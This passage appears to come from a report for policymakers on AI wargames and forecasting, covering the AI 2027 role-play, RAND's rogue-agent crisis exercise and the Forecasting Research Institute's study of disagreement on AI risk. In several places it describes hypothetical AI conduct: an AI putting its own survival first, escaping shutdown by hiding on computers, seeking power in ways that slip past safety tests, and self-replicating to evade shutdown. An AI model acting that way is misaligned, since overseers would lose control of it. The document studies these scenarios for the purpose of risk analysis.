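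The facilitators also described how running the games had changed their own views. This is partly circular, because a facilitator who thinks treaties are fragile will tend to rule that a secret project succeeds, watch the treaty collapse, and become more certain. She can learn from the players about moves she had not thought of, though this varies by role. Many players had some idea of what a US president cares about, but far fewer knew what the head of an AI laboratory does, so moves in the company roles may depend heavily on the briefing.

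One stated aim of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk from AI. A race that ends badly serves that aim, unlike a quiet decade in which offices slowly adopt AI. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, the designers also wanted decision-makers to stress-test their assumptions. The two aims conflict when a minister arrives already afraid of a race, because the game will probably confirm her fear. She would learn more from a session in which progress stalls halfway along the tree. The storylines still raise useful questions, such as who would verify an agreement and what would happen if someone stole a company's most advanced model during the talks.

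### The AI 2027 exercise

The AI Futures Project runs a role-play exercise based on its scenario *AI 2027*. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who took part, describes about a dozen people around a conference table, playing roles that included the US president and his chief of staff. One man represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represents a few months, during which AI improves at the pace set in the scenario. Someone from the project guides the game.

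Adler played the AI. He rolled dice at the start to determine its values, and got a character that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The roll was random, but the designers have to decide what each result means. If four of the six faces gave a misaligned AI, disaster would be more common than if one did. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the team that nobody has solved alignment, so they would probably object less to the misaligned goals on the team's list than to the timetable, which leaves institutions very little time to build the safeguards the two recommend.

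Adler also points out that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than his. The other players therefore have to imagine what the AI could do, and their beliefs can decide who wins. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* gives a player's account of a game with well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI openly went rogue, and the players took a few months to shut it down internationally and unplug the servers. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players counted this as a loss because they largely agreed that it would find some way to expand its power, though no move in the game had shown this. People who trust ordinary safeguards could have called the same position a win.

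Another player has described two variants of the AI Futures Project's exercise. In the first, the US government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the player expects it to be. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent government, and it would not accept the risk of extinction or American dominance. The other human players acted much as people expect their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

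The player attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States had far more computing power, so China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China had nothing to offer a United States that didn't care about the risk, and even Brazil would not back its proposal. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly.

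The two games illustrate how a belief about one government can change who wins, but they are no evidence that it would. If the humans won half of all games whichever government was competent, two games would still produce this pair of results a quarter of the time. The AI player also draws the AI's goals from a range of possibilities, so the two games may have had different AIs. In the second, the AI sought power within some ethical limits, and the American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for blatant misbehaviour. The player was also unsure whether real systems would be as persuasive as the ones in these games, where an AI can take over largely by advising people. The choice of variants was not neutral either, because the one the humans won was close to the AI Futures Project's own proposal for a US–Chinese slowdown, which Semafor identifies as *AI 2040: Plan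 A*.

A game can keep its original storyline even when its subject changes. In September 2025, animal advocates adapted the exercise for 19 leaders of their movement in Warsaw, adding roles for meat companies, campaigners and funders. Like an earlier run, it ended with the United States and China heading for war and animal welfare sidelined. One participant concluded that the chance to influence the future for animals was closing rapidly, though three hours of play is weak evidence for that. The organisers said that next time they would make players use more of their moves on animals.

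In a Contrary Research simulation inspired by *AI 2027*, five teams submit their decisions and an AI game master, instead of a human facilitator, works out what happens. The organisers say that results depend on strategy and negotiation, without dice or luck. The results also depend on the language model's predictions of how governments will behave, which players can't question in a debrief as easily as they could question a person.

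### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND's exercises have a narrower purpose, which is to find out what the US government would need in an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", which RAND held over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour run, participants acted as the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security, with the facilitator as National Security Advisor. Participants represented the interests of their office but did not have to imitate any real person who held it.

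In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents are spreading through digital systems worldwide and taking over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they don't communicate.

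Participants' advice depended on whom they blamed:

- If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If an AI had gone rogue, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks.

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so participants in all four runs suggested investing in ways to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly. They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Participants also asked for backup systems, a way to shut down selected machines, and a channel to China for talking about rogue AI. They disagreed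 about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

RAND fixed several important parts of the exercise in advance. It set the scenario 12 to 18 months in the future, with technology and politics otherwise much as they were. It also prepared the second turn beforehand, so the attackers turned out to be rogue AI agents whatever the participants had recommended. The exercise can therefore show what people advise once control is lost, but not how likely that loss is or how it would happen. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but they were reacting to the extent of the spread described in the scenario. The researchers say they emphasised loss of control because the potential harm is so large, although it is unclear how it might happen.

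The exercise also rests on the belief that US policy on AGI will probably develop through crises and not mainly through laws passed in advance. RAND told its notetakers to listen for key issues, capabilities and plans, and the findings are lists of these. A participant who thought the government should have restricted such agents years earlier had less chance to say so, although some runs included the question of what could have been done beforehand.

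The participants also differed from typical officials. Of the 50 people who took part across the four runs, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations and 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in the fourth run. RAND also sought out people who already worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it. The link between whom participants blamed and what they advised is still the most useful result here, because it appeared in every run. But it comes from notetakers' records of the discussion, and nobody reports asking participants to write down whom they suspected.

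### Design choices and their costs

These exercises leave different things open, and a ministry that copies one of them also copies its assumptions.

| Exercise | What the designers fix | What the players decide | Who judges the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, structured version | Roles, technology tree, scarce talent | Research projects, deals, secret and public actions | Dice and a facilitator |
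| AI 2027 exercise | The pace of AI progress and the range of goals the AI may have | What governments, companies and the AI do | A facilitator |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency | Both turns of the crisis, including who attacked | What to advise the president | Nobody, since the advice doesn't change the second turn |
| Contrary Research's simulation | A starting world inspired by *AI 2027* | Strategy and negotiation | A language model |

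A detailed narrative like RAND's gives every group the same problem, so an organiser can compare their answers, but nobody can challenge the premise. An open narrative lets people find things the designers had not thought of. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that used an open narrative to explore AI systems that detect disease outbreaks. Groups of four or five experts first acted as a defence advisory committee and proposed useful AI capabilities. They then acted as terrorists deciding whether to use them, and finally as officials who had to deploy them safely. As terrorists, they concluded that the AI would make it harder to design a dangerous pathogen. They worried more that someone could feed the system false data to hide a real attack, which was not the danger that public debate had stressed. Because each group discussed its own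 invented technology, the workshop cannot provide a measure of how large the risk is.

An organiser can tell players what to believe, for example by asking someone to play a worried and competent China. This lets a group explore a belief that nobody in the room holds, but the player may act out a caricature. If people keep their own beliefs, their reasoning is more realistic, but the result depends more on who was invited. Roles also change how people think. Avin and colleagues cite one experiment in which people with the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on their role, and another in which players interpreted the same briefing differently. Organisers should therefore use the debrief to ask people what they think out of character. It also helps to give each group three roles in turn, as Batalis and colleagues do, so that nobody spends the whole day defending one position.

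The clearest way to find out which belief leads to an ending is to run the same game many times with a single change, such as strong inspectors instead of weak ones. But results vary a lot between games. If a treaty survived in half of the games with weak inspectors and in 80 per cent with strong ones, an organiser would need about 40 games of each kind for a good chance of detecting the difference. The total of 80 is nearly twice as many as the facilitators of Intelligence Rising ran in four years. It is easier to play one game up to the decisive moment, split the players into two rooms with different rulings, and compare what they do next. This doesn't produce reliable percentages, but it shows the officials which of their conclusions depended on the ruling. RAND plans a similar comparison, in which later groups may be able to trace the attack quickly.

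None of the organisers of these exercises appears to have measured participants' beliefs beforehand and compared them with how the game turned out. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether worried players produce worse endings or the game makes people worried. The experiments on roles come closest, but they were not about AI.

The ministry could fill this gap with little effort. Before the treaty game, each official would privately write down the chance that a signed cap lasts five years, the chance that inspectors would catch a cheat, and which side would cheat first. They would answer again after the debrief and a few months later. The facilitator should answer too, since her rulings depend on her estimate of the inspectors. One drawback is that players can infer from the questions what the organisers are interested in, and some will play accordingly. The ministry could also have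 a similar group read a written account of the game and answer the same questions. If the readers' answers shift as much as the players' do, the officials could have read an account instead of playing.

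## Finding the questions that divide people, and revising beliefs

If the officials write down their estimates before and after the treaty game, the ministry will know whether the game changed their views, but not what else would change their minds or why two colleagues who watched the same treaty collapse drew different lessons. One way to find out is to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on a larger question. If the larger question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, one official's crux might be whether testers will find, by the end of 2030, an AI system that can copy itself to other computers and evade shutdown.

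### Scoring a crux

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, March 2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues define a crux as a question that would change beliefs a lot on average, allowing for how likely each answer is. They use this definition to score questions. In meetings, people often call something a crux because one answer would shock them, even if they think that answer almost impossible. The study calls such events "red flags".

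Suppose two officials consider the same yes-or-no question.

| | Worried official | Sceptical colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 20% | 20% |
| Risk if yes | 30% | 2% |
| Risk if no | 5% | 0.75% |

Each person's present belief must equal the average of their two possible later beliefs, weighted by the chance of each answer. For the worried official, 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. If she expected the answer to leave her more worried on average, she should already be more worried now.

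The simplest score for a question is the expected squared change in belief. A yes to her crux would move her by 20 percentage points and a no by 5, so its score is 0.2 × 0.20² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.010. The most informative question possible would settle whether the catastrophe happens, and it would score 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Her crux scores about 11 per cent of that maximum.

Squared changes almost ignore people with low estimates. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent hardly registers, though it doubles the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore use a logarithmic scale for what they call the value of information. This formula for the size of a change reproduces their worked examples:

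change = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

The logarithms are to base 10, and the score is the average change over the two answers. The worried official's score is 0.019, or 13.6 per cent of her maximum, which is close to the result from squared changes. The choice of scale matters more for her colleague. The question is worth 0.25 per cent of his maximum in squared points and 1.9 per cent on the logarithmic scale.

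### Will the answer bring people together?

A question can inform both officials without reducing their expected disagreement. They are now 9 points apart. A yes would widen the gap to 28 points (30 against 2), and a no would narrow it to 4.25 (5 against 0.75). Both give a yes a 20% chance, so the expected gap is 0.2 × 28 + 0.8 × 4.25 = 9 points. The expected gap always equals the current one when two people agree on the chance of a yes and the same person stays more worried either way, because neither expects their own belief to change on average.

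The institute's second score, the value of discrimination, also measures disagreement on the logarithmic scale. It adds the change from the first person's belief to the second's and the change back. On this scale the officials' disagreement should grow by 9.6 per cent, because the rise after a yes outweighs the fall after a no. The institute would call this question a divergent crux.

A convergent crux is a question whose answer should reduce disagreement. Usually, the people involved agree about what each answer would mean but disagree about how likely each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example in which Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent and Bob puts it at 40. Both would put it at 90 per cent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1 per cent if it didn't. Alice gives such growth a 1 per cent chance and Bob gives it 44, so they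 will agree almost completely once they know whether it happened.

To calculate the expected disagreement, the institute needs a single probability that the answer to a crux is yes, so it multiplies the two people's odds and takes the square root. Neither person holds the combined estimate, and it can make a crux look more promising than either of them thinks it is. In the institute's study, two participants under the aliases Blake and Yael put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.2 and 22.9 per cent respectively. Yael gave their best crux a 31.5 per cent chance of a yes, and Blake gave it 15 per cent. With the combined estimate of 22 per cent, their disagreement should shrink by about 5 per cent. Using Yael's estimate alone, the gap in percentage points wouldn't shrink at all, and using Blake's, it would shrink by about two points.

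Rosenberg and colleagues describe the 5 per cent as a narrowing from 22.7 points to 21.48, but their inputs give a final gap of about 21.7. They seem to have applied the percentage from the logarithmic scale to the gap in points, which makes a small effect look slightly larger.

### Eight weeks of argument

The study behind these scores was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, usually by agreeing in advance what evidence would change each side's mind. The institute ran it in April and May 2023, because AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction after its 2022 tournament. Critics had suggested that the superforecasters had not seen the best arguments or spent enough time on them.

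| | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject | Nine superforecasters and two subject experts |
| Selection | Recommended as clear speakers for the worried view; expected to put the risk above 10% | Had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and explained it well |
| Median time spent | 31 hours | 80 hours |
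| Median risk at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median risk at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The risk here is that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years. A future in which people survive under the control of AI systems doesn't count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they came to think that kind of takeover was more likely than extinction or collapse.

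Participants argued in an online forum, and every two weeks each sceptic had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators sat in on about 35 of the calls. The two groups and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into precise questions. Participants answered most of these in ten minutes and spent about an hour on each of four others.

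The groups understood each other fairly well. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written about itself. Both sides could explain, for example, the arguments that killing everyone is hard and that nobody knows how to align a powerful AI system. Most participants were satisfied with the opposing group, though three of the 11 concerned participants were not.

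The participants' estimates hardly moved. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of those six attributed the change to the news that GPT-4 had come out and that politicians had begun to take AI risk seriously. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose slightly, while their average fell from 0.54 to 0.46 per cent.

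The exercise was also lopsided, because only the sceptics received extra reading on the case for concern and question sessions with experts from DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff recommended or approved members of the concerned group. The design was a better test of whether sceptics would change their minds after hearing the other side at length than of whether concerned people would.

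*Risk Analysis* published a version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in its December 2025 issue, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

### What each camp would listen to

The table gives the group's median answers to six of the questions, all about events by 2030. The medians in a row come from different people, so they will not average out as one person's answers would.

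| Question | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can replicate on its own, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
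| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| There is a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology that could cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

For each group, the most informative question due to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the alignment researchers became less worried, the concerned group would too, but the median sceptic wouldn't move at all. One sceptic said they shouldn't be swayed by a change of mind among researchers who thought so differently and hadn't convinced them so far. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly treat their peers' views as a sign of new evidence, though people could also simply be deferring to their peers. This may be the project's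 most useful result for studying shared belief systems, since it suggests that such a system includes beliefs about whose judgment to trust.

The first question in the table was the best convergent crux. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, it would reduce disagreement more than any other question due by 2030. METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would test for the abilities in question. Sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical argument but said that a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned group expected the abilities to appear eventually, so it would become somewhat less concerned if they had not appeared by the end of 2030. Most of the expected convergence comes from the case where they do not appear by then. Both groups' median estimates would move in the same direction, but the concerned group's would move further.

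Some popular topics had little bearing on people's estimates. The median person in each group would not change their estimate if US growth averaged 4 per cent a year to 2030, or if the government required tests before developers released AI systems. Several participants pointed out that growth had reached 4 per cent before without AI.

Ten of the 22 participants said they would be more worried if the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, while eight said they would be less worried and four said their level of worry would not change. Both camps were divided. Some people thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI systems, and others thought it would show how dangerous the systems had become. A scenario team that uses rapid growth as a driver should ask people what they think that growth would indicate before deciding whether the scenario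 is good news.

### Why so little movement?

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that neither lack of effort nor misunderstanding explains much of the disagreement. The questions for 2030 explain little of it either, as the answer to any single one would remove only 5 to 10 per cent. One reason is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute also notes that probably no question could remove most of a large disagreement, since people who knew of one would already disagree less.

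The two groups agreed more about the long run. Both thought that AI able to outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields would probably exist by 2100 (the median probability was 90 per cent for sceptics and 88 per cent for the others). They also gave similar chances that AI would cause a terrible outcome, including extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being, over the next thousand years.

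| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time to 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics expected much the same amount of trouble as the concerned group, but later. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Sceptics expected a "long tail" of tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and decisions not to deploy powerful systems. These beliefs are close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, though the sceptics' dates are much later.

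The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the question covers milder outcomes and a very long period, and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years. One reader of the institute's summary asked whether the 2450 question covers people who choose to rely on AI advisers that serve their interests, or who gradually merge with machines. Sceptics and worried participants may have imagined different outcomes. For a ministry planning to 2040, the first row of the table matters most, and there the groups differ by a factor of nearly five.

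That leaves what Rosenberg and colleagues call worldviews. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. More facts about AI models don't help much, because the two sides would still disagree about which past cases are relevant. Koçak and colleagues, who analysed podcasts, also traced disputes about extinction mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs, but they could not determine where those beliefs came from.

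The study was small, and the organisers chose people for their firm and opposite views, so these participants are a poor guide to how others respond. People who already know the main arguments have little reason to change their minds when they hear them again.

### Who changes their mind, and when

The Harvard event in March 2026 supports this explanation, because newcomers changed their views much more than experts did. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. A moderator then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

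| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups began with similar estimates, so the talk seems to have created the difference. The result for experts is based on two people. The organisers waited until after the event to ask people how much they had heard before it, and someone surprised by the talk might well have remembered knowing less. The study had no comparison group, its results leave out about half of the audience, and Soares co-wrote it with the moderator, Greg Kestin. They treat the accompanying rise in people's confidence as evidence of real belief updating, but a one-sided talk could raise confidence whether or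 not its claims were true.

Other studies of persuasion have similar weaknesses. *Paper Summary* reports that, in tests of media items about AI extinction risk on 500 American and Dutch adults, between 26 and 64 per cent of participants became more aware of the risk, depending on the item. The researchers counted anyone whose estimate of the risk rose as more aware and treated a fall as no effect. If people who learned nothing gave slightly different answers the second time, many would still have counted as more aware. Subtracting the falls from the rises, or adding a group that watched something unrelated, would have given a fairer figure.

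Concern about extinction doesn't seem to displace other worries. Huber, writing for the University of Zurich, describes research by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues in which people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI stayed alert to its present harms. This gives a team reason to doubt that its "extinction" and "present harms" groups compete for attention. Revised estimates also don't necessarily lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation.

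In these studies, people faced an hour or less of persuasion. Researchers who work on a joint project with their opponents spend far longer, and they usually get new data at the end. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) draws on surveys and interviews with 29 scholars who took part in 13 such projects. In the survey, about 34 per cent said that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they hadn't, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Scholars seldom gave up their theory, but many learned when it held and when their opponent's did. All of them had finished their projects, so the sample leaves out collaborations that broke down. The AI participants moved less, perhaps because they could only name the evidence they wanted and then wait until 2030 for it.

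Scenario planners hope that their method makes people less sure of a single future. In experiments that Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, people tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through scenarios. Later experiments had mixed results. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in 2013 that scenario planning made management students less sensitive to the wording of a choice. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues reported in 2015 that scenarios had no consistent effect on transport planners' confidence. Instead, the planners liked an investment more if it did well in the scenario they had read, and less if it did badly. If that is typical, a ministry that shows its staff one vivid scenario will probably shift their preferences towards whatever works in it, while several contrasting scenarios should at least shift them in different directions.

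### A public revision: the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project has revised its published beliefs repeatedly, in both directions, so readers can examine why they changed. In December 2025 it replaced the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*. The new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because the forecasters now assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. In early 2026 the project compared the predictions *AI 2027* had made for 2025 with data. It found that progress on measurable quantities had run at very roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

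In April 2026, the project moved its dates forward again. Kokotajlo's median for an AI system that could replace a company's human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. New models had done well on METR's tests of how long a task AI can complete, METR had revised the tests, and the forecasters concluded that the length of these tasks was doubling faster than they had thought. Most of the change came from data, but the forecasters still had to decide how much weight to give recent results against the longer trend, and how long a task an AI must manage before a company can do without its programmers.

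If every step ran at the 65 per cent pace, the superintelligence that arrives at the end of 2027 in the story would arrive around spring 2029. But the second half of the story depends on AI speeding up its own development, so a slow first year is weak evidence of how fast that part would go. The slow start could also mean that this speed-up begins too late to matter, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The team graded its own predictions, but it had published them beforehand and so could not adjust them to fit the results.

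A long run of revisions in one direction would be a better sign of poor forecasting than such changes alone, which some readers take as proof that the forecasters don't know what they are doing. People should expect their later beliefs to equal their present ones on average, so nobody should be able to predict which way a good forecaster will move next. The institute's 2022 participants look worse on this test, because both groups underestimated progress in AI.

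A team with its own model can separate the effects of data from the effects of assumptions by running the model four times. In an invented example, a ministry's median date for a milestone has moved from 2032 to 2029.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old assumptions | 2032 | 2031 |
| New assumptions | 2030 | 2029 |

New data accounts for one year of the change, and new assumptions account for two. The officials can ask whether they would have changed the assumptions if the data had come out the other way. If not, they may have adjusted the model to produce the answer they already expected.

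### Keeping a record of beliefs

Most ministries have no model, but they can still keep a record. The record needs signposts, which are observable events with dates that would let people tell which way the world is heading.

1. **Record the belief.** Each person privately answers a question that someone can later check, such as "Will the United States and China have a binding cap on the computing power used to train AI models by the end of 2035?", and gives a probability and a main reason. The ministry keeps the groups' answers separate, as it did with the plausibility estimates.

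2. **Choose signposts and ask what they would mean.** A signpost for the cap might be "By the end of 2028, American and Chinese inspectors have visited a data centre in each other's country." One official gives the cap a 10 per cent chance and the signpost 5 per cent. If the visits happen, she would raise the cap to 50 per cent, which means that she has to lower it to about 8 per cent if they don't. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the second figure from people's other answers, but a team should ask for it directly and then check the sum. If she says she would stay at 10 per cent without the visits, her answers contradict each other, and the conversation about why is often useful.

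3. **Include a signpost that each group takes seriously.** The two camps in the institute's study had almost no top cruxes in common, so a list drawn up by one group will rarely move the other. One or two questions should be ones on which the groups disagree about the answer but not about what it would mean. The list should also include a red flag for each group, even if its members think it very unlikely. The sceptics gave two escalating disasters caused by AI, with many deaths or very large damage, a chance of about 0.25 per cent, but they would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent if it happened.

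4. **Agree who decides.** A panel chosen by the concerned group was to rule on whether alignment had a solution, which gave sceptics little reason to care about the verdict. For its main question on AI regulation, the institute planned a panel with equal numbers of forecasters from each camp's recommendations. Wording needs the same care. On the question about replication and shutdown, a reader quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's online discussion argued that one of the criteria would be far harder to meet than the others for models that need specialised hardware. Another problem is that people picture different events. If someone already expects AI to be dangerous, "evades shutdown" suggests a system that resists a government, whereas a sceptic may think of a glitch in a test that technically meets the criteria.

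5. **Return on the date, even if nothing has happened.** People notice an AI disaster, but few notice that none has occurred. Much of the convergence that Rosenberg and colleagues expect depends on worried people becoming less worried when the replication test finds nothing by 2030, and they will only do so if someone asks them.

6. **Log the reason for every change.** Four labels cover most cases: new data, a changed assumption, a corrected mistake, and other people's views. The official's record might look like this.

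| Date | Chance of a cap by 2035 | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 10% | First estimate | Each side has a motive to cheat |
| January 2029 | 8% | New data | No inspections by the end of 2028, as planned in step 2 |
| June 2029 | 15% | Changed assumption | She now thinks electricity use could reveal large training runs without inspectors |
| September 2029 | 12% | Corrected mistake | She had counted voluntary pledges as binding |

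The ministry should compare the entry for January 2029 with what she said in 2027. If she had stayed at 10 per cent, she might have had a good reason, for example that the two governments had agreed on inspections for 2030, or she might have been protecting a view she had defended in front of colleagues.

The label "other people's views" needs the most care. If ten officials raise their estimates in the same month because a respected adviser raised his, the average will jump even though only he has seen anything new. The log should name the adviser so that the ministry can ask what changed his mind and count his reason only once.
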